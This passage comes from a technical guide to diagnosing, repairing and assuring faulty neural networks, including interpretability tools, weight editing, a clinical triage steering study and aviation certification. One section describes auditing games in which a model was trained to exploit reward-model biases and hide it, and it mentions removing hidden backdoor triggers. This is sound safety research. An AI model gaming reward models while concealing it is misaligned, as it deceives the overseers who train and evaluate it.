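The feature may also affect other behaviour. Suppose the engineer sets "minor complaint" to its average and the failure rate for chest pain falls from 60% to 10%, but the model now marks 40% of requests for repeat prescriptions as urgent. The feature may push the model towards "routine" for every message, in which case it doesn't explain why the model fails on chest pain. She would have missed this if she had tested only urgent messages.

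The usual control, a comparison with randomly chosen parts, doesn't always reveal the problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that affected how the small model Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities. Setting all 12 to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer, measured in logits, by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. The selected neurons also mattered for ten new questions.

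When Yavuz gave these neurons the values they had taken on questions about other capitals, the model's preference barely changed. Their values were almost the same for every question, so they could carry little information about which capital was right. Setting them to zero had removed a constant signal that the answer depended on, so that result doesn't show that the neurons hold knowledge about capitals. Similarly, deleting the line of a program that opens the customer file would change every tax amount, although that line doesn't compute tax.

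The effect of a feature can also vary between inputs. Lee and colleagues cite research in which steering failed on some prompts and had unintended consequences on others. In another case, a feature for refusing requests, which researchers had found in chat conversations, did not carry over to ordinary web text. An average can hide such differences. If removing a feature fixes the fault for 12 of 20 messages, has no effect on 5 and makes 3 worse, the average improves, but the explanation is wrong or incomplete for the other 8. The engineer should find out what those 8 have in common.

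### Several explanations can fit equally well

Researchers often explain a behaviour by naming a circuit, a set of connected parts of the network that produces it. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate. Several different circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and the same circuit could have more than one valid interpretation. So when an explanation passes these tests, others might pass too.

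Yavuz found something similar in pretrained language models. The interpretability company Goodfire had reported that removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B made it answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar". To find out how much of such a group is necessary, Yavuz ran a related experiment on three smaller models. The questions needed two steps, such as from the film to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, "Simba", while replacing 12 random neurons never did. Activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect came from simply disturbing the model.

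Twelve neurons have 2^12 = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. On the *Lion King* question, the right four neurons were enough to change Qwen3-1.7B's preference, while Gemma-3-1B needed at least seven and Llama-3.2-1B at least eight. Yavuz also found pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common but could each change the preference. Such pairs existed for 3 of 10 questions in the Qwen model, 7 of 10 in the Llama model and 7 of 8 in the Gemma model, though Yavuz identified them only by comparing logits, not by checking the text the models wrote. An engineer who had found one of these subsets could correctly report that changing it was enough to change the answer, but not that it was the only part responsible.

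Researchers disagree about how much this matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that, in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights, searches using different inputs found circuits that differed in structure but did the same job. If so, it matters little which of them an engineer finds. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits changed with defensible choices in the analysis, and that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Two careful analysts could then diagnose the same failure differently. The engineer can check which applies by repeating her analysis with other reasonable settings and comparing what the explanations predict for new messages.

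### Faults that researchers planted

It is hard to score a diagnosis when nobody knows the true cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a fault into a model on purpose and asking investigators to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, set up such an "auditing game". Their model did whatever it believed reward models would rate highly. (Reward models are networks that score answers during reinforcement learning.)

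Researchers first trained a language model on invented documents about a study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. The model also acted on biases that the training had not reinforced, which suggests that it had learned the general objective of doing what reward models favor.

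Four teams who knew nothing about the model's objective investigated the model, and three identified the objective. Their techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The result shows that such an investigation can succeed, but not how much each technique contributed.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a model with the same hidden objective to compare tools. Their investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6 working as an agent, succeeded if its report established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. In runs without access to the training data, natural language autoencoders raised the agent's success rate from below 3% to between 12% and 15%. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe and then found a description of this as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders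 gave no reliable gain. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but not what the biases had in common.

The tool still failed more than 85% of the time, and its success depended on where the researchers applied it. Descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented documents almost immediately, and the autoencoders didn't help them further. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the fault came from a later stage of training and mostly searched there. Anthropic calls the game a "toy model of misalignment" and says it interprets the results cautiously.

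Planted faults can also be easier to recognise than natural ones, as Xu and Gao found with planted errors in agents' logs. If researchers have trained a model to keep a word secret, for example, an investigator can list the concepts active just before the model replies and look for one that appears nowhere in the conversation. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that this strategy works on some models with planted faults. It doesn't help when an ordinary phrase in the prompt causes the failure.

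### Faults that nobody planted

Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested tools on natural faults. Their procedure, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), automates the kind of experiment that the clinic's engineer did with the apology:

1. The target model answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes-or-no question that identifies this behaviour in a single answer.
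3. Working as an agent, Opus 4.6 tests possible causes with about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the target answers another 30 times, and a different model uses the yes-or-no question to count how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the explanation, and the researchers keep only explanations that score at least 8 out of 10.

An investigation costs about $1.90 in fees for the investigating model. One investigation targeted Google's Gemma-3-27B, using a prompt to explain a script that contained the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds the result down and adds "min". For randomNum(10, 2), the first two steps give a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of its 30 answers contained this kind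 of mistake. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, only 1 of 30 answers contained it.

The agent also tested other explanations:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
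| Add a comment that explains what the parameters do | 73% |
| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

Gemma made the mistake just as often without the rest of the script, so the rest of the script was not the cause. It made the mistake mainly when both names suggested the limits of a range. The agent also rejected the idea that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code. But asking for bugs halved the failure rate, so this reluctance may have played some part. Karvonen and colleagues treat the written explanations as fallible and base their scores only on the measured effects of the edits.

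They turned these measurements into claims, such as "renaming the parameters would change how often the mistake occurs by at least 30 percentage points". A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was at most 15. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It did this with and without a tool, much as Parnin and Orso compared programmers with and without a ranked list.

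The researchers tried three tools: natural language autoencoders, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). The predicting model could use a tool up to five times for each claim.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim receives a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. If a predictor assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 to two true claims and 0.6 and 0.2 to two false ones, the true claim has the higher probability in three of the four possible pairs, so the score is 0.75. Guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including those from repeating the test with two other predicting models.

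| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| With activation oracle | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

No tool improved on reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The tools also didn't help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or when the researchers allowed more tool calls. Three of the study's four authors had worked on natural language autoencoders, and Karvonen had helped develop activation oracles, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

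The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The natural language autoencoder stated that one caused the other for only 3 of the 479 true claims the researchers examined. Its descriptions could also mislead the predicting model. In one case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc", a name the user had never mentioned and that Gemma had copied from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predicting model concluded that Gemma had thought of a famous name and that changing the default would make no difference. Without the descriptions, it had judged this claim correctly.

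### What the tools add to a good guess

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend natural language autoencoders mainly as a source of hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether such a tool is needed to generate them. They took four cases from the earlier paper, including Claude unexpectedly switching to other languages and ignoring a calculator result, and described each behaviour without mentioning its cause. They then asked Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, whose training data predated the paper, for their five best guesses at the cause, and repeated this ten times.

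For every behaviour, the tool's explanation was among each model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Mismatched language pairs in the training data were Opus 4.1's first guess in 9 attempts and Opus 4.5's in 3.

This doesn't make the diagnosis of the language switching less likely to be right, since the researchers did find the mismatched pairs. But somebody could have thought to look for them without reading any activations. The comparison may be unfair to the tool, because Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and deciding what to describe is part of an investigation. Still, asking a language model for guesses takes almost no effort, so an engineer should do it first. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model will usually produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses, which leaves the harder job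 of finding out which guess is right.

CHIVE did not test activation patching, ablation or steering, which may well help with that job. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, because a model that could change activations would come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict.

Editing the prompt could change every cause in the study, so anyone who can run the model can test these causes directly, as the clinic's engineer did. Tools that read activations would be most valuable where no edit can settle the question, such as when a model may have suspected that it was being tested but didn't mention it. The study contains no such cases, but Karvonen and colleagues still consider their result a bad sign for the tools in those cases. It is hard to disagree, because people have less reason to trust a tool's output when they can't check it if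 the tool adds nothing when they can.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Critics of sparse autoencoders often compare them with much simpler methods. For instance, an engineer can change a model's behaviour by putting an instruction in the prompt, or find the direction for a concept by taking the average activations on texts that contain it and subtracting the average on texts that don't. On AxBench, a benchmark for such methods, sparse autoencoders did worse than even simple baselines.

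Some defenders of sparse autoencoders dispute the measurements. *Steering LLMs? Actually, Sparse Autoencoders can outperform simple baselines* is a reply to AxBench. Lee and colleagues, who are otherwise critical, cite Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders trained on code. Researchers improved a model's performance on programming tasks involving regular expressions (patterns for searching text) by changing related features.

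Another defence is that the two methods have different purposes. Someone who subtracts averages must already know which concept to look for, while an autoencoder learns its features without labels. OpenAI's researchers, for example, had not specified a "toxic persona" in advance. Critics answer that an autoencoder has a fixed number of features and that nobody has shown it reliably finds the important ones. The auditing games partly support them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that in earlier work, agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. An engineer who doesn't know where a fault came from can't be sure that her autoencoder was trained on the relevant data.

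Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn of Anthropic have argued that interpretability researchers are still working out the field's goals and need room to explore without fixed benchmarks. That is reasonable for a young field, but it is a poor reason to leave a particular diagnosis of a model's fault untested, because a hospital may have to decide this week whether to keep using the model.

On this evidence, engineers can use sparse autoencoders to find candidate features, as OpenAI did. They then need to change those features and measure the effect, because a feature's label alone is not enough to diagnose a fault.

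### A checklist for a claimed root cause

An engineer can put these questions to her own diagnosis, and a hospital or regulator can put them to a supplier's:

1. **What result would have refuted it?** Check whether anyone wrote down the prediction before running the test.
2. **How often does it hold?** Ask for the number of runs and inputs, and look at the results for each input as well as the average.
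3. **What were the controls?** Changing randomly chosen parts should have little effect. Giving the suspected parts their values from unrelated inputs shows whether they carry information about this case.
4. **What else changed?** Look for effects on answers that were right before.
5. **Does it survive a repeat?** Another analyst should reach a compatible explanation with a different random seed, baseline or autoencoder.
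6. **Which rival explanations did the investigators test?** Give a language model a description of the failure and see whether it suggests any that they missed.
7. **Did it predict anything new?** Compare its predictions with those of someone who has read only the inputs and outputs.
8. **Could someone have changed the cause?** An active feature is an error inside the network. The root cause lies earlier, for example in a batch of examples, a reward or a line of code.
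9. **Has anyone removed the cause?** For a fault in the data, this means retraining without the suspected examples and comparing the result with a model retrained without the same number of random ones. Suppressing a feature may stop the failure and leave its root cause in place.

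## Repair the fault and check for side effects

Suppose the clinic's engineer has confirmed that mislabelled training examples make the model sort chest pain as routine. The most thorough repair is to correct the labels and retrain the model. But only the model's developer can do that, it may take months, and patients will keep sending messages in the meantime. So she also needs repairs that act further from the cause, and a way to check what else each one changes.

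### Five kinds of repair

The table starts with the repairs furthest from the cause. The times are rough and depend on the size of the model.

| Repair | What it changes | Cost and speed | Typical side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or filter | The model's input, or what happens to its answer | Minutes to hours, without access to the weights | Affects harmless requests too |
| Steering | Activations, every time the model runs | Hours to days, with access to the weights | Disturbs other behaviour that depends on the same direction |
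| Weight edit | A few tables of weights, permanently | Minutes to hours for a single fact | Changes related facts |
| Further fine-tuning | Many or all of the weights | Hours to days, plus the work of writing good examples | Damages unrelated abilities |
| Retraining with corrected data or rewards | All the weights, from before the fault entered | Days to months | Produces a new model, which may differ in ways nobody tested |

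The engineer could add "Treat chest pain as urgent wherever it appears in the message" to the system prompt within the hour. The model would receive this instruction with every request, including those unrelated to chest pain. It could do harm that nobody notices at first, as Anthropic's instruction to keep answers short did.

A filter is ordinary code, so she can read it and test it separately. A filter that sends every message containing "chest pain" to a nurse would catch this failure whatever the model answers. It would also send the nurse "my chest pain has gone, thank you" and miss "my chest feels tight". Like the students who patched the Tetris symptom, she would leave the fault in place, and the same bad labels may have affected the model's answers about other symptoms.

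Fine-tuning on corrected examples changes the model itself. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, warn that fine-tuning a full model is expensive, and that the model may fit the corrections too closely and lose unrelated knowledge. Engineers can limit this by adding terms to the loss, as Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, did when they changed facts in three language models:

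loss = λ₁ × (loss on the corrected facts) + λ₂ × (loss on facts to keep) + λ₃ × (loss on ordinary text)

The three λ values set how much each term counts. The second and third terms discourage changes that damage other behaviour, but only behaviour that their examples cover.

Retraining removes the root cause. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most straightforward way to remove personal data from a language model, but infeasible because of the cost. Retraining costs less if the fault entered late, because the developer can repeat just the last stage of training. Retraining can also come too late for models already in training, as OpenAI found with its goblins.

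### How a weight edit works

Researchers developed weight editing mainly to correct single facts. ROME, a method from 2022, treats one table of weights, W, as a memory that turns a key into a value. As Park and Jo describe it, the key is a list of activations at the last token of the subject, such as "Messi". The value carries what the model associates with that subject, such as playing for Barcelona. Before the edit, W multiplied by the key k gives the old value v. The edit adds a change Δ so that the same key gives a new value v*:

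(W + Δ)k = v*

The editing program finds v* by adjusting the layer's output until the model gives the new answer, such as "Inter Miami", a high probability. The smallest change to W that then satisfies the equation is

Δ = (v* − v)kᵀ / (k·k)

where kᵀ is the key written as a row, so that the product is a table of the same shape as W.

Suppose each key and value has two numbers. The value's first number favours "Barcelona" and its second favours "Miami". W multiplies the key's first number by (2, 0) and its second by (1, 0), then adds the results. To move Messi to Miami, the edit replaces (2, 0) with (0, 2).

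| Player | Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messi | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| A team-mate with a similar key | (0.6, 0.8) | (2, 0) | (0.8, 1.2) |
| A player with an unrelated key | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The edit also moves the team-mate to Miami, because his key overlaps with Messi's. ROME reduces this side effect by using statistics about the keys of many other subjects. A later method, AlphaEdit, allows only changes that leave a chosen set of facts unaffected.

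A fault like the clinic's is harder to edit. It seems to depend on what comes before the symptom, so there is no obvious single key.

### Whether the location of a fact matters

The ROME paper used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that corrupts a prompt's subject with noise, then restores the original activations at different layers to see which ones bring back the right answer. Choosing the layer this way relies on the intuitive assumption that an edit works best where the fact is stored.

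Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They edited each fact in nine different layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that fact and layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

Part of the reason may be that ROME's average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, which left little difference between layers for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, tracing can correctly show where a fact is during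 a run without predicting where an edit will work.

Later work supports the warning about tracing. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that causal tracing located the Eiffel Tower's connection with Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo found that the best layers for editing overlapped with those tracing identified but did not exactly match them, so they chose layers by trying them.

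Guo and colleagues also found that locating parts by their effect on the output often worked no better than updating the whole model. Editing the layers that look up a fact, before later parts of the network turn it into an answer, worked better. In one task, they changed the sport that the models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. They then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. Up to 63% of the old knowledge returned when they had edited the parts that causal tracing identified, compared with about 20% when they had edited the lookup layers. These figures come only from this task because in the others the old knowledge returned too easily or hardly at all, whichever parts they had edited.

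Boglioni and colleagues trained invented people's personal details into randomly chosen weights of two models, so they knew which weights held the data. They then applied three existing methods for removing knowledge. They measured precision as how often a weight that held the data showed more sign of the removal than one that didn't, so chance is 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515, while a simple method that the researchers restricted to the right weights scored 0.915.

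The researchers then fine-tuned the repaired models on other personal data and asked for the removed details 200 times. Models repaired with the method restricted to the right weights leaked the fewest email addresses, but the best existing method was equally effective for numerical details. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training may spread knowledge more widely than this experiment did.

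Knowing where a fact is stored therefore seems to matter less for changing an answer than for removing the knowledge behind it. An engineer who only needs the right answer can try editing several layers and keep the edit that works best. If she has to remove a patient's address from the model, she should check whether further training brings it back.

### The clinical triage study

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, March 2026) tested four repairs on a task very similar to the clinic's. Two language models had to say whether each of 400 cases contained a hazard that required action. A physician had written 200 of the cases, and the other 200 were anonymised messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. Three physicians judged the cases independently and settled disagreements by consensus, which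 gave 144 hazards and 256 harmless cases.

Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the hazards (45%), and Steerling-8B detected 51 (35%). Steerling-8B is a concept bottleneck model, so its computation passes through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that people can inspect and change.

The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to separate hazards from harmless cases in Qwen. Its AUROC was 0.982, where 1 is perfect. The network therefore seemed to contain much of the information needed for the right answer, even when its answer was wrong.

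They then tried to correct the answers in four ways:

1. **Concept steering:** set 20 hazard-related concepts in Steerling to chosen values.
2. **Feature steering:** train a sparse autoencoder on Qwen, which gave 3,695 features associated with hazards, and set the top 20 to their average on detected hazards.
3. **Activation patching:** find the direction from the average missed hazard to the average detected one, and add it to Qwen's activations at layer 22.
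4. **Truthfulness separator vector:** add the same kind of direction at layer 23, where the probe had worked best.

The table gives the main result for each method. The two rows on concepts cover only the cases that the physician wrote.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| The same with random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
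| Feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Concept steering did no better than changing concepts at random. The result in the table came from switching the hazard concepts off, which should have made the model miss more hazards. At strength 1, patching, the separator vector and a random direction each broke as many answers as they corrected. At strength 5, the separator vector gained 10 cases while a random direction lost 6, so the vector probably had some real effect. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10, where the separator vector still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected.

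The gap between the probe and the answers is probably smaller than the 53 percentage points Basu and colleagues report. They subtract the share of hazards detected from an AUROC, although the two measure different things. They also scored the answers with a program that searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have benefited from differences between the sources of the cases. The physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A classifier that recognised only which set a case came from would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

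The corrections are uncertain for similar reasons. Some may have changed only the wording of an answer, from a phrase the program missed to one it recognised. The researchers also calculated the separator vector from the same cases they tested it on, which tends to make the result look better than it is. The comparison counts only hazards, so it doesn't show how many harmless messages a method turned into false alarms.

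The test of feature steering was especially weak. Basu and colleagues trained their autoencoder on only 62,662 tokens, compared with the 136 billion OpenAI used for GPT-4o. They think later layers compensated for the changes. But no answer changed even when they set random features, so the intervention may not have worked as intended.

The study is therefore poor evidence about how much hazard information Qwen contains, and it doesn't rule out that better steering would work. But it does show that a strong internal signal isn't enough by itself to let an engineer correct the answers. Basu and colleagues suggest using the probe as a separate alarm that sends doubtful cases to a person. The alarm would filter cases by activations instead of words.

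### Repairs guided by internal knowledge

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, May 2026) collects cases in which knowing how a model works led to a useful change. One group used influence functions to find mislabelled examples and improved a model's accuracy. Another used them to find demonstrations that were harming a robot's training, and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. A third disturbed a model's internal representations during training, which removed hidden triggers for bad behaviour and made the model more robust.

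Concept bottlenecks have also worked. Lee and colleagues describe a model that assessed knee arthritis from X-rays and did significantly better when medical experts corrected its concepts. The knee model may differ from Steerling in that its predictions depended on its concepts. In Steerling, 99.92% of concept activations were below 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and Basu and colleagues conclude that the concepts contributed very little to the computation. An engineer should therefore check that the output depends on a concept before relying on changes to that concept.

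In three of these four cases, researchers changed the training instead of correcting a finished model while it ran. For the clinic, this suggests using attribution to find the mislabelled examples and asking the developer to retrain the model. Orgad and colleagues want more interpretability research to aim at practical results. However, they admit that successes like these are a small part of the literature, and they call targeted repairs "not yet fully practical".

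### Steering compared with prompting

An alternative to steering is to add a sentence to the prompt, which takes almost no effort. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a model better than interpretability-based methods on AxBench. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) also found prompting stronger overall. Steering could match or beat it for the broadest behaviours but fell well behind as the behaviour became more specific.

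Most steering methods add a direction with the same strength at every token. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes a method that learns from successful prompts how strongly to steer at each token. The method compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and on giving a model a persona, but prompting remained better for complex instructions. According to *From Weights to Activations* (2026), few studies compare steering directly with fine-tuning, so there is less evidence for choosing between those two.

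The clinic's engineer should therefore try an instruction first. Steering makes more sense when an instruction has failed or the behaviour is broad, like the misalignment that OpenAI suppressed by adding back the "assistant persona" feature.

### Count what the repair breaks

Programmers guard against side effects by regression testing, which means running the old tests again after a change. They can concentrate on the code that depends on the line they edited. An engineer who repairs a language model has no such list, so she has to test much more widely:

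- **The original failures, reworded.** Guo and colleagues found that many edits worked for the original wording but failed when they asked the same thing as a multiple-choice question.
- **Similar cases that should stay the same.** For the clinic, these include routine messages that mention the chest.
- **A large random sample of ordinary cases.** She should also look at the results for each language and group of patients separately.
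- **General abilities.** Standard benchmarks can reveal broad damage.

Suppose the clinic has 10,050 old messages with reliable labels, and the model sorts 10,000 of them correctly and 50 wrongly. A repair fixes 40 of the 50 errors, or 80%, but it also makes the model fail on 1% of the 10,000 messages it used to sort correctly. That adds 100 new errors, so the total rises from 50 to 110, and accuracy falls from 99.5% to 98.9%.

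A repair reduces the number of failures only if

b < fF / C

where F is the number of old failures, f the share of them that the repair fixes, C the number of previously correct cases and b the share of those that it breaks. Here the limit is 0.8 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.4%. The rarer the original failure, the less damage a repair can do before it makes things worse.

A small test can easily miss such damage. If the repair breaks 1% of correct cases, a random sample of 100 will contain no new failures 37% of the time. To be 95% confident that the repair breaks fewer than 0.4% of correct cases, the engineer needs 748 randomly chosen cases with no new failures, by the formula for reproducing a rare failure.

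She also has to allow for chance, because the model doesn't always give the same answer. If it fails on each of the 50 messages in 60% of runs, about 20 of them will come out right the next time without any repair, and some of the 10,000 will come out wrong. She should run the unrepaired model a second time on all the messages. If 20 old failures come out right in that run and 30 new ones appear, the repair accounts for about 20 of the 40 fixes and 70 of the 100 new failures.

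Whether to accept the repair also depends on how serious each kind of failure is. Suppose the 40 fixed cases were emergencies the model had marked routine, and the 100 new failures are routine messages it now marks urgent. The clinic should accept the repair if it considers one missed emergency worse than 2.5 false alarms, even though overall accuracy has fallen.

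## Argue that a learned component is fit for use

The clinic's engineer has repaired her model and counted what the repair broke. Someone now has to decide whether the clinic should use it, and will want evidence and an argument that it is safe enough, which engineers call assurance. Aviation's strict, detailed rules for assurance rely on people being able to read a program.

### What DO-178C asks for

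DO-178C (2011) is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. The work it requires depends on the software's development assurance level. The levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where one would have no effect on safety, according to The Air Current.

At the stricter levels, developers divide each requirement for the system into requirements for the software, and keep dividing those until they are detailed enough to code from. They record links in both directions between each requirement, its code and its tests. An auditor can follow the links from requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and from code to find lines that no requirement calls for. Those lines might do something nobody intended.

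Developers also have to measure coverage, the share of the code that their tests exercise. They write the tests from the requirements, run them, and look for code that the tests missed. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself, which is called modified condition/decision coverage.

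Suppose an aircraft may reverse its engines' thrust only if the pilot has pulled a lever and either the left or the right wheels are on the ground. Four tests are enough:

| Test | Lever pulled | Left wheels on ground | Right wheels on ground | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Allow |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Block |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Block |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Allow |

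Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the lever, tests 1 and 3 only in the left wheels, and tests 3 and 4 only in the right wheels. If the programmer reversed the last condition by mistake, the code would check whether the right wheels are off the ground. Tests 1 and 2 make the decision both true and false, which is enough for level B, but the faulty program would pass both. Test 3 would reveal the fault, because the program would allow reverse thrust in the air.

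If the tests don't run some of the code, the developers have forgotten a test or a requirement, or written code that shouldn't be there. Traceability and coverage therefore help people find behaviour that nobody asked for or checked.

### Why neither carries over to weights

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain that people have trouble linking a neural network's weights to requirements because they can't interpret the weights. They can still link a requirement such as "multiply each activation by its weight" to the code that does so. But that code is the same whether the network keeps an aircraft on the runway or steers it off, so the link doesn't show that the network steers correctly.

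Coverage is easy to achieve but gives an engineer almost no information. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a single test can achieve 100% coverage, because every input passes through the whole network. A simple layer does contain one decision, whether a unit's sum is negative. But the same line of code makes this decision for every unit, so one image will usually produce both outcomes.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute for code coverage called neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. Ten random inputs ran all the code of the networks they studied but activated at most about a third of the neurons, so the new measure could at least distinguish a small set of tests from a large one. Their tool found thousands of wrong answers by searching for inputs that activated unused neurons and made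 similar networks disagree.

That success doesn't show that neuron coverage was the reason, since disagreement between networks is already a good sign of a mistake. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues tested the measure itself in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020) by generating tests with and without an incentive to raise coverage. Tests with higher coverage tended to detect fewer defects, use inputs that were less natural and produce a narrower range of answers. Li, Ma and colleagues had reported in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that, in test sets of natural inputs, coverage did not correlate strongly with the number of inputs misclassified.

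The toy layer that stores "French", "dog" and "date" in two activations shows one reason why high neuron coverage can leave much untested. A French text about a dog makes both activations positive, so with a threshold of zero, this single test gives 100% neuron coverage. The test doesn't check how the layer handles dates, or texts with all three features, which the layer can't tell from texts with none. When no test has run a line of code, a programmer can read that line to see what is untested. An inactive neuron doesn't correspond to any requirement, and an active one may stand for several things, only one of which was in the test.

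### What testing alone can establish

Without those links, an engineer could try to show by testing alone that the component rarely fails. If it runs for n independent hours without a failure, the formula for reproducing rare failures gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on its failure rate per hour. The table compares this bound with the targets in aviation guidance for large aircraft, which depend on the severity of the failure.

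| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | In years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | One in a billion | 3 billion | 340,000 |
| B | Hazardous | One in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 |
| C | Major | One in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 |

Butler and Finelli made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that somebody who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for 10,000 hours without failing should give it only an even chance of surviving another 10,000. If it fails and somebody repairs it, the count strictly has to start again, because the repaired program is a different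 one.

Ten thousand computers, each simulating flights at 100 times real speed, would get through 3 billion hours in about four months. But the bound holds only if the simulator presents every situation as often as it occurs in real flights. If the simulator leaves out a pattern of glare that occurs once in a million hours, and the network always fails on it, the true failure rate is a thousand times the target for level A.

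Redundancy doesn't solve the problem either. If three components each fail once in 1,000 hours, and fail independently, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that testing can't establish this independence, for the same reason that it can't establish the one-in-a-billion rate. Independence is also unlikely for networks trained on the same data, because they can all learn the same flaw.

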